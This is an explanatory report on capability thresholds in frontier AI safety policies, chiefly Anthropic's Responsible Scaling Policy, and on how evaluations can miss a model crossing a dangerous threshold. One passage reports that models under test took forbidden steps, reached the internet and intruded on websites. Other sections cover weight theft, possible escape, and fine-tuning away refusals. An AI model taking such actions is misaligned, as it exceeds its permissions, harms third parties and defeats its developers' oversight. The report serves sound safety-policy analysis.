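# Passing a dangerous-capability threshold between evaluations: how it happens and what can be done afterwards

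## What a capability threshold is and what it means to overshoot one

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer says stronger safeguards become necessary. Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety policies, which tie each threshold to tests of how close a model is to it and to protections that must be ready by the time a model reaches it. Anthropic issued the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, named METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an early advocate of the idea. Some laws now rest partly on company frameworks, including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's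 RSP v3.0*.

The arrangement's weak point is timing, because a model's abilities grow throughout training and can grow afterwards, while its developer measures them only occasionally. A model can therefore cross a threshold before anyone at the company knows it, or before the promised protections exist. This is called overshoot. Anthropic (2023) used the word in version 1.0 of its policy to describe the danger of training past a line at which it had meant to stop.

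### A threshold, a test and a set of safeguards

One example of a dangerous capability is helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the threshold at significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, covers a narrower category, chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, but still concerns the same kind of user. Such users matter because few people have the expertise to make such a weapon. Nick Joseph, then Anthropic's head of training, explained to 80,000 Hours in May 2024 that if a model makes non-experts as capable as experts, more people could kill on a large scale.

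No developer can test for this ability by asking a novice to build the weapon. A test that came out positive only at the threshold would also be of little use, since the dangerous model would already exist. Joseph therefore distinguished red lines, the abilities that Anthropic considers dangerous, from yellow lines, which are warning-sign evaluations set to trigger before a model reaches the threshold, so that there is time to act. For Claude 3, Anthropic began its biological tests with multiple-choice questions, reasoning that a model that answered them poorly could not help anyone very much. It then ran trials to see whether people did significantly better at relevant tasks with Claude than with a search engine.

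Version 2.2 required safeguards meeting two standards to be ready when a model reached the weapon threshold. Under the deployment standard, Anthropic had to show that people trying to misuse the model, with realistic resources, were highly unlikely to get dangerous help from it consistently. Under the security standard, it had to protect the model against theft by criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not by state programmes that specifically target the company. If Anthropic could not make a convincing case that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

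The link between threshold and safeguards has loosened since then. Up to version 2.2, Anthropic committed to pausing training or holding back a release if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), splits the safeguards into those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and those it recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described this as dropping the pledge to pause. For the weapon example the change is small on paper, because Anthropic still plans to keep its existing protections or better ones. For the automation of AI research, the two sets of safeguards are far apart. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security that could stop the best-resourced states, while its own plan is to pursue ambitious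 research projects towards that security.

### What counts as a model's ability

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. Joseph estimated that this stage has historically taken perhaps 99% of the computing in many cases. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful ones, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more carefully chosen material. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Developers also save versions of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which they can test before training ends.

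A capability threshold applies to what elicitation could bring out of a model. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test, through better prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time. A model may have dangerous knowledge even if it is a poor assistant because it has only been pre-trained, or if it is a finished assistant that refuses questions about culturing pathogens. In 2023, Anthropic counted a model as past a threshold if it already had the ability, or could gain it through post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training bill. Fine-tuning on that budget can almost certainly remove trained refusals, so the company considered refusals irrelevant to whether a model had crossed the threshold.

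### Harm from use and harm from possession

The 2023 policy divided the resulting dangers into two classes. Deployment risk comes from people using the model. For example, a customer might extract weapon instructions through the public service, or an employee might do so through an internal one. Containment risk comes from the developer simply possessing the model. Someone might steal the weights and run them elsewhere, or the model might escape the company's control on its own during internal use.

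Even elaborate safeguards against deployment risk can leave containment risk unchanged. Anthropic's current products illustrate this. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It still released the model, in two forms, and did the same with the next version in November. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers (automated filters) block most biology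 research tasks, and an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead.

The filters and the vetting are not part of the weights, so a thief could run the model without them and fine-tune away any remaining refusals. The developer could not patch or recall the stolen copy, which might become more dangerous over time. In 2023, Anthropic noted a small risk that a stolen model might be able to survive and spread on its own once someone found better post-training methods.

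Overshoot therefore matters even before release. If a model first passes the weapon threshold in the tenth week of a four-month training run, the public won't have access to it for some time. But from that week the company's machines hold a file that a terrorist group would want, and it may be protected only by security that the company thought sufficient for a weaker model. For this reason, Anthropic promised in 2023 to have its containment measures in place before training such a model, and its deployment measures in place before deploying one.

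The risk of a model escaping is harder to assess than the risk of theft. In 2023 Anthropic thought that a model at this level would be unlikely to overcome even simple security measures around its own weights, but the record since then is less reassuring. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July 2026 that models under test took steps their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Some of those models got onto the internet and intruded on websites, so far without significant consequences. These incidents fall far short of a model stealing its own weights, but they happened during testing, where safeguards between a model and its customers don't apply. Anthropic's policy now also requires its periodic Risk Reports to cover unreleased models in internal use, where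 the company judges that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

### Three ways to overshoot

A model overshoots a capability threshold when it passes the threshold before the developer has detected this or has the required safeguards in place. The overshoot begins when the model passes the threshold and lasts until the developer both knows this and has the required safeguards working. Overshoot can also be measured by how far the model's capabilities exceed the threshold, because a model that stays in training keeps improving during this period.

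A model can therefore cross a threshold without overshooting it. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5.1 is past the weapon threshold, but the company knows this and has the safeguards running. A developer that installs safeguards early because it cannot rule out a crossing also avoids most of the harm of discovering one late, though under the strict definition the overshoot lasts until the discovery.

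A developer can overshoot a threshold because the model crosses it between tests. Developers train models in discrete sizes, and a serious test takes weeks of work and often some fine-tuning, so they test at intervals. In 2023 Anthropic chose to test at every fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), with a sixfold safety buffer between the test's trigger and the actual threshold. New prompting methods and tools can also take a finished model over the threshold without further training, so Anthropic set a limit of three months between tests as well. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its latest round of tests had finished three days late and said that the delay had allowed better elicitation. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work, although a longer interval also gives a model more time to cross the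 threshold untested.

A developer can also test the model and miss the crossing. A model with safety training may fail a biology test because it refuses to answer, and weak testing methods can also produce a failing score. Anthropic found in the same review that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester has the model reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which the tester keeps the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Missing a crossing is in one respect worse than not testing for it, because the developer has a result that wrongly puts the model below the threshold and may release the model on that basis. Under the 2023 policy, if a released model turned out to be able to pass the dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers and check existing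 uses for serious risk.

A developer can also detect the crossing but have no adequate safeguards ready. It can stop training and restrict access the same day, but it cannot build security measures that take a year. If a model was found to have passed the threshold during training, Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to lock down access to the weights immediately and convene senior staff, including the chief executive, to consider whether to delete them. The policy aimed to avoid this situation with a test that would trigger while the model was still just below the threshold, followed by a pause until the safeguards were ready. In that case the safeguards are also late, but there is no overshoot because the model has not crossed the threshold.

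### False alarms and crossings in dispute

In a false alarm, the test triggers although the model is far below the threshold, because the test was too easy to pass. At first this looks the same to the developer as a real crossing, and under the 2023 policy it would pause training in either case. Anthropic would then analyse the model thoroughly, write new tests and resume training. A false alarm wastes time and money, whereas overshoot leaves a dangerous model without the protection it needs.

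Telling the two apart can take a long time. Anthropic warned in 2025 of a period, possibly a substantial one, in which it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raised a related complaint about the next higher biological threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts who could develop novel weapons. In Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.2, no report that expert teams wrote with the model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agreed that the model was below the threshold, but pointed out that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have put it above. He also doubted that the method would catch a real step change in advance.

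The best public example of a disputed crossing involves a different kind of threshold, the point at which AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards, and in early November it added that this had already happened. (TechCrunch reported the same admission, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.) METR, which had read Anthropic's August risk report without redactions, calculated from the company's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards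 thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models. If the minority view is right, Anthropic failed to recognise the crossing for almost four months, even though it was looking for it.

How far past a threshold can a model get before its developer finds out, given the evaluation intervals, buffers and tests that developers use in practice? What can the developer still do about such a model once its weights exist?

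## Evaluation intervals and the safety buffer

Anthropic's September 2023 rules were the first explicit scheme for limiting how far a model can advance between tests. They required a test at every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. Anthropic wanted a sixfold safety buffer, so it intended the tests to trigger when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes both timing rules in use in spring 2024.

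The buffer is how far a model can advance before becoming dangerous, and the model can advance a full interval unobserved. If both were fourfold, a model could fall just short of triggering one test and be exactly at the capability threshold when the next began, leaving no margin for the weeks that test takes. Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during the evaluations.

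### How developers estimate effective compute

Raw training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, understates progress because training methods also improve. If a developer doubles its compute and adopts a method that needs half as much compute to reach a given ability, its effective compute rises fourfold.

To estimate the figure, a developer needs a baseline, which it can build by training models of several sizes with the old methods and plotting how their performance improves with compute. It then measures the new model's performance and uses the curve to find how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. In 2023, Anthropic suggested measuring performance by cross-entropy loss on a test set, which captures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic defines a K-fold rise in effective compute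 more exactly, as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from training the baseline model with K times the compute.

The right interval between evaluations depends on which tasks are used to measure progress. A model could improve modestly at predicting general text but much faster at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and an interval based on general text would then be too long for the dangerous ability. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets more closely related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question.

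The estimate also describes a pre-trained model, so it excludes later gains from better prompting, tools and fine-tuning. Anthropic had no metric for those gains and used calendar time instead.

### How much slack the buffer leaves

Let T be the effective compute at which a model reaches the capability threshold. With a sixfold buffer, the test triggers at T/6. In the worst case, the developer tests a model just below T/6, so the test does not trigger and training continues. The next test comes after effective compute has grown fourfold, to just below 4T/6. That test triggers, and effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of about 1.5 to reach T.

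This factor of 1.5 is the slack, the buffer divided by the interval. A developer can increase it by testing more often or by making the test trigger earlier. Anthropic thought that higher levels of danger might require either, and gave testing at every doubling as an example. With a sixfold buffer, that would raise the slack to 3.

The calculation changes if the first test understated the model's ability. The error can be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, g, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the ability that better elicitation would have revealed. A model that appears to be just below T/6 is then really at about gT/6, and it reaches about 4gT/6 by the next test. If g is above 1.5, the model has passed the threshold by then.

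| Understatement (g) | True position when the first test fails to trigger | True position at the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.17 T | 0.67 T |
| 1.5 | 0.25 T | 1.0 T |
| 3 | 0.5 T | 2.0 T |
| 5 | 0.83 T | 3.3 T |
| 7 | 1.17 T | 4.7 T |

At g = 5, the model is still below the threshold when the developer clears it at the first test, but a further 1.2-fold increase takes it across. It then trains above the threshold for most of the interval and reaches 3.3 times the threshold by the next test. Above g = 6, the model is already over the threshold at the first test.

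The second test triggers in every one of these cases. But if it understates ability by the same factor as the first, it places the model at two thirds of T regardless of the model's true ability. Under the 2023 policy, a developer who saw that result would treat the model as approaching the threshold, and so would pause training and prepare safeguards. The developer would have no reason to lock down the weights, which is the policy's response to a model already past the threshold.

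If a training run adds effective compute at a constant rate and takes t days to reach two thirds of T, it will reach T after 1.5t days. The slack therefore lasts t/2 days, or half the time the run has already taken. A run that reaches the test after 60 days leaves 30 days to get a result. By 2025 Anthropic was aiming to finish its testing and the resulting decision within about a month. If training continued in the meantime, a month would use up all of those 30 days, and a faster run would pass T before the decision was made.

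Post-training improvements also use up the buffer. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic informally estimated that they had contributed a factor of about 3 a year. At that rate, three months of improvements contribute a factor of about 1.3. A model that grows fourfold in pre-training and also gains three months of better post-training has advanced by a factor of 5.3 since its last test, just within a sixfold buffer. These gains are also uneven. After testing Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic's teams guessed that three more months of elicitation work, without further pre-training, had a 30% chance of taking the model past the warning line for autonomy.

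### What the calculation takes for granted

The arithmetic holds only if the developer has put the trigger in the right place, which requires knowing where T is. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) quotes the boundary for Claude 3's autonomy test from the model card. To reach it, the model had to pass at least half the tasks, succeeding at each in at least one attempt in ten. To show that a model with this score is sixfold below the dangerous level in effective compute, Anthropic would have needed a curve of task success against effective compute that extended as far as a dangerous model, which nobody had trained.

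Yellow-line tests, which should trigger before a model reaches a red line, only partly solve this problem. One of these tests can be a simplified red-line task, such as an autonomy task without the awkward step of registering a misspelled copy of a company's web address. A model that cannot do the simplified task cannot do the full one, so the yellow line must come first. But this doesn't establish the distance between the two lines, which is needed for the calculation.

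In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict a buffer's size with its techniques. It had relied instead on past observations and rough predictions. If the true buffer in that domain was only threefold, a model could have reached 4/3 of T before the next test, even with perfect elicitation.

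Anthropic's procedure for false alarms could correct a buffer that was too wide, but a developer learns that a buffer is too narrow only when it finds a model already past the threshold. In that case, Anthropic's policy called for a detailed post-mortem followed by changes such as more frequent tests.

The calculation also assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. Anthropic wrote that, ideally, the scaling laws leading to dangerous capabilities would be smooth, and a developer could predict when those capabilities would arrive. But it reported in the same post that each new generation of models had shown emergent capabilities, which made the properties of future models unusually hard to anticipate. An abrupt gain affects the calculation in the same way as a test that understates a model's ability. If a fourfold rise in compute brings the improvement that the earlier trend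 predicted for a tenfold rise, a model that started just below the trigger finishes past the threshold, at 10/6 of T. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic judged the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were then improving more smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

A developer has more control over elicitation than over the other assumptions, but not complete control. Anthropic considered it impossible to guarantee that testing reveals every relevant ability, because domain-specific training, better prompts and fine-tuning can all make a model more effective. It also saw no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous capability and training the model to have it. A developer therefore has no natural point at which to stop testing and conclude that g is 1. With slack of only 1.5, an error need not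 be large to cause overshoot.

### Is timely detection a flawed assumption or an engineering problem?

*Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* raised an early objection to the scheme. Vaniver thought the policy's core assumption was that a developer can either predict dangerous capabilities or discover them by testing before deployment. But tests can prove only that a capability is present, so a failure to find one is not proof of safety. Vaniver also thought that capabilities might appear suddenly and at an unknown time. He accepted that testing at set steps of scaling lowers this risk, but was not convinced that Anthropic's steps were small enough.

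A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that a company specifically looking for signs of a dangerous capability should be able to notice them before the capability appears. The commenter thought that building a safety buffer into the tests was a good solution to the timing problem. Vaniver asked what probability the commenter meant by "should". The commenter answered that more sensitive tests can make the probability almost arbitrarily high, and so considered this "an engineering problem, not a flawed 'core assumption'".

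The commenter is right that a larger buffer can compensate for any error of known size. To avoid overshoot, the buffer has to exceed the interval multiplied by g. With a fourfold interval and g = 5, it would have to be more than twentyfold. But a larger buffer also triggers the alarm earlier. Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, counting post-training improvements. At that pace, a sixfold buffer gives about six months' warning and a twentyfold buffer about ten. A developer using the larger buffer would have to finish its safeguards four months sooner or pause for those four months, even though its model would be much further from being dangerous.

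The harder problem is that the developer does not know g. If it knew how much its tests missed, it could correct the scores directly. Instead, it has to choose a buffer by guessing at the limits of its own elicitation, and it has to guess at the size of any sudden gain in the same way. A narrower form of Vaniver's objection therefore still holds, because engineering can make a test more sensitive but cannot show that it is sensitive enough.

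Vaniver had a second objection, which larger buffers do not address. However early the alarm comes, a model will at some point pass from one category to the next, and he thought it safer for that to happen inside a company that already has the stronger security. If a test reveals a dangerous model at a weakly protected company, it may be too late to secure the model, and the pause itself might alert thieves. He pointed out that the policy did not specify what researchers should do if they saw a 10% chance that the next fourfold step would trigger the test. He read the policy as keeping a model in the lower category until a test triggered, and would have preferred something closer to the opposite presumption.

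Anthropic moved partway towards his position in October 2024, when it adopted a rule to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under this rule, the model still has the weaker protections while Anthropic decides.

### How the rules changed

The October 2024 revision, version 2.0, kept the fourfold interval and lengthened the calendar limit from three months to six. At the estimated rate, six months of post-training gains amount to a factor of about 1.7. Combined with a fourfold rise in pre-training, the total factor is 6.9, so in the worst case the new interval would have exceeded the old buffer.

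The old buffer had gone, however. The same revision removed the sixfold figure because, according to Anthropic's changelog, the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". In its place came several requirements that rest on judgement:

- Testers had to match the resources that a realistic attacker would have, including fine-tuning and expert prompting.
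- They had to forecast informally whether further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full round.
- They left some headroom for a model that someone might steal, or modify through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, in the months after testing.

By version 2.2, the executive responsible for the policy could also shorten the interval if a model was barely below a threshold, by limiting further training to less than a fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were in place. This addresses the worst case, in which a model has little room to improve before it crosses the threshold. But the limit was optional, and it depended on the test correctly measuring how close the model was to the threshold.

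Version 3.0, in force from February 2026, contains neither a compute interval nor a numerical buffer outside its changelog. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet say in much detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. The policy's deadlines now concern publication. A Risk Report is due every three to six months. If Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. For an internal model that poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must do the same within 30 days of determining that the model qualifies, so a model that crosses a threshold unnoticed does not trigger this deadline. Neither the interval nor the buffer reappears in Anthropic's published summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3, although version 3.3 refined the rules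 for updates between reports.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the new design as resting on flexibility and a "strong argument", with trust in the company as its central principle. The change makes the policy harder for outsiders to challenge. Anyone could use the 2023 figures to calculate how far a model might overshoot and object that the buffer was too small, but they can't do this with the later wording. However, Anthropic had never been able to show that the sixfold buffer existed in every domain, so the 2023 figures were less precise than they appeared.

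OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an adequate safety buffer but didn't give its size. By the reasoning above, the buffer would have to be larger than sixfold, since a sixfold buffer like Anthropic's would have left Google DeepMind no slack. Both companies replaced these figures with more general language in their 2025 revisions.

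The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. It sets no common compute interval or buffer. Each signatory chooses when to run lighter tests during a model's life, and can define these trigger points by time, training compute or stage of development. It must also build in a safety margin for the right sources of error, under-elicitation and improvements after the assessment, but it decides how large those errors might be.

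### Margins stated in risk

A buffer in effective compute measures how much more training a model can undergo before it becomes dangerous, but not how much harm it might do in the meantime. Anderson-Samways and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in March 2024, proposed stating the thresholds themselves as an absolute yearly risk of catastrophe, as regulators do for hazardous industries. They used a survey of the maximum risk that authorities tolerate for accidents killing at least 1,000 people. The loosest limit was one such event in 10,000 years, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive set in 1991 and later tightened tenfold. The strictest was one in 10 billion years, the Czech standard for hazardous facilities. The risk that authorities consider broadly acceptable is generally a hundred times lower than the maximum.

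The authors tentatively suggested setting Anthropic's highest danger level somewhere in the range of maximum tolerances, and the second-highest, which covered the weapon threshold, a hundred times lower. Both levels would refer to the risk before safeguards. The hundredfold gap separates two capability thresholds rather than a test's trigger and a threshold, but it would serve a similar purpose, because stronger protections would begin at a level of risk well below the maximum.

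They argued for absolute figures partly because of Anthropic's provisional wording for the highest level, under which AI would have become the primary source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. They took this to mean that the risk from AI equals the risk from everything else. By one estimate, the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster without AI is above 1%, a hundred times the most permissive industrial limit. A relative threshold also moves when the background risk moves, and it lets a company choose whichever estimate of the background risk suits it. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* makes the related argument that defined risk thresholds make a commitment falsifiable and prevent a company from changing the criteria later.

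A risk margin directly concerns the harm people want to prevent and allows comparison between biology, cyberattacks and autonomy, but it is hard to measure. A developer can estimate a fourfold rise in effective compute from its training records, whereas no test gives the yearly probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Anderson-Samways and colleagues conceded that very low probabilities are hard to measure and recommended using qualitative thresholds alongside them.

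A developer also cannot convert a compute buffer into a risk margin, or the reverse, without knowing how risk grows with capability. A sixfold compute buffer would equal a hundredfold risk margin only if risk rose with roughly the 2.6th power of effective compute, and no data exist to estimate that relationship. The industrial limits differ by a factor of a million, so the choice of standard would matter far more than the hundredfold margin below it. A developer that adopted risk thresholds would still need capability tests to detect when a model was getting close, and those tests would need their own interval and buffer.

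## Why a checkpoint test can understate what a model can do

In May 2024, Nick Joseph told 80,000 Hours that his biggest reservation about Anthropic's policy was under-elicitation, which happens when a test scores a model below what it could do with more or better effort from the testers. He thought it was fundamentally hard to show that a team had tried as hard as possible to elicit a particular dangerous capability. He cited the saying "No negative result is final," because a better researcher might succeed where the first one failed.

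Testers can fall short in several ways, and researchers have measured some of them.

### The cost of leaving out a technique

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much techniques applied after a model's main training improve it. A ten-point rise on a maths test and a ten-point rise on a knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress, so they used a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is also the measure used for g in the buffer calculation. They calculated it by comparing the training compute of models that reached the same score with and without the technique.

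Toolformer, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. Many of the estimates are minimums like this one, because the comparison doesn't show how much larger the plain model would have to be to match the improved one.

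| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computing per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.31% | Same |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
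| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test; lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| An agent program that divides up the work and keeps notes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and having a second model choose | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. At that price, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000, amounts that many organisations could afford even if they could never train such a model themselves.

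On these tests, leaving out a single technique could therefore use up the 1.5-fold slack in Anthropic's 2023 rules several times over. But the gains are often narrow. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic and little else. The researchers ran no experiments and took their figures from the papers that introduced the techniques. Those papers probably favoured tests on which the techniques worked well. The researchers were not highly confident in any single estimate, but they thought the estimates were informative taken together.

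The figures also measure how much a test understates a model's capability when the tester omits a technique, which is different from the error in a careful test. A competent tester already asks for step-by-step reasoning, so that technique no longer adds to the shortfall. The remaining shortfall depends on how much the model would gain from techniques the tester has left out, including ones that don't exist yet.

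### Testing before post-training

A checkpoint from the middle of a training run has usually had no post-training, so it may fail tasks that the finished model could do.

METR (2024) measured this effect on the raw pre-trained GPT-4 and two later releases. It ran each model as an agent, in a simple program that let the model issue a command, see the result and decide what to do next. The 195 tasks included building a small web server, repairing a faulty one and answering hard science questions with web access. The raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release on 30%. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate by about as much as moving up a model generation, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

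Joseph told 80,000 Hours that the jump from Claude 2 to Claude 3 was bigger than the gap Anthropic's rules allowed for. If the jump between generations at OpenAI was similar, a tester who used the raw GPT-4 would have missed more capability than that gap.

METR then tried to improve the June release further by adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise an agent's ability dramatically once the underlying model has been competently fine-tuned, although it still expected substantial room for improvement.

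Both figures have known weaknesses. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% is probably too low, and it chose some tasks because an agent had already succeeded at them, which could exaggerate the differences. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it didn't try obvious methods such as training the model on human demonstrations. OpenAI had also presumably worked to make its model good at ordinary tasks like these, and METR thought easy improvements might remain in dangerous areas where OpenAI hadn't done that work.

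Developers should give a checkpoint at least a quick version of post-training before testing it. This takes time and staff in the middle of a run, and the quick version may be worse than the final one.

### Refusals that hide knowledge

Post-training can also lower a score, because a model that refuses a question gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer. Anthropic deals with this by testing a version without the refusal training, as Joseph explained.

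*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of a model's capability refusals can hide. The researchers, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, had no access to unrestricted versions of the companies' models, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that test knowledge relevant to weapons but are harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone planning an attack might ask, and kept the 39 that an automated filter classified as unsafe.

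OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with only 10–15% of the open-ended unsafe requests. On the multiple-choice questions, o1 scored 70–75%, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. A tester who used only the open-ended requests would have missed o1's lead of 15 to 30 points. GPT-4o scored about as high as o1 on the multiple-choice questions but complied with half the unsafe requests. Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence that a model could guide someone through real laboratory work, but they show that a low compliance rate is a poor measure of a model's knowledge.

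Refusals may become a larger source of error as models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap in dangerous capability between open models with and without safeguards grew with model size.

In March 2025 Bowen and colleagues also reviewed how companies tested. OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic used what it called a low-refusal version for its weapons tests but did not say how often that version still refused. Google's published tests of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing.

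Outside testers were less able than the developers to measure what the models could do. METR and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, mostly tested the finished models with their safeguards on, possibly because they could not get other versions. An independent test is supposed to catch what the developer missed, but it can't if safeguards hide more of the model's capabilities from the tester than from the developer.

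Removing the refusals isn't always simple. If a developer trains a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, there is no earlier version without refusals, and the developer has to make one for the test.

### Weak prompts, tools and scaffolding

Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, for example by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. The best-known case of poor scaffolding involves an OpenAI model, a Meta test and a Google team.

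Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo had the top original score on the buffer overflow tests, at only 0.05. A buffer overflow is a common flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Project Naptime, a testing framework from Google's Project Zero security team, raised the top score to 1.00 (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). On a harder set of tests about memory corruption, it raised the top score from 0.24 to 0.76.

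In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) separated the effect of scaffolding from the effect of repeated attempts. With the Naptime scaffolding, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the buffer overflows on a single attempt and 100% with several. Most of the gain therefore came from the software around the model, whose weights had not changed.

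Glazunov and Brand still thought that these tools needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact. Naptime then developed into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in early October, only about four months after the benchmark result. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day. The whole system had advanced, so this finding can't be read as a second measurement of GPT-4 Turbo.

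Later gains in this field came from both better models and better tools. According to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, models began to find real bugs in production software in 2025 as they reasoned better and could take in more code at once, and as purpose-built tools matured. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the finalists' systems detected 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% a year earlier. Anyone who had tested the earlier systems and concluded that the field could not do much better would soon have been wrong, whether models or tools contributed more to the gains.

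More elaborate scaffolding doesn't always help. METR also ran GPT-4 inside two publicly available agent programs, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple program. A tester who had chosen either one would have underestimated what the model could do, with no sign that anything was wrong.

### Too little computing time and too few attempts

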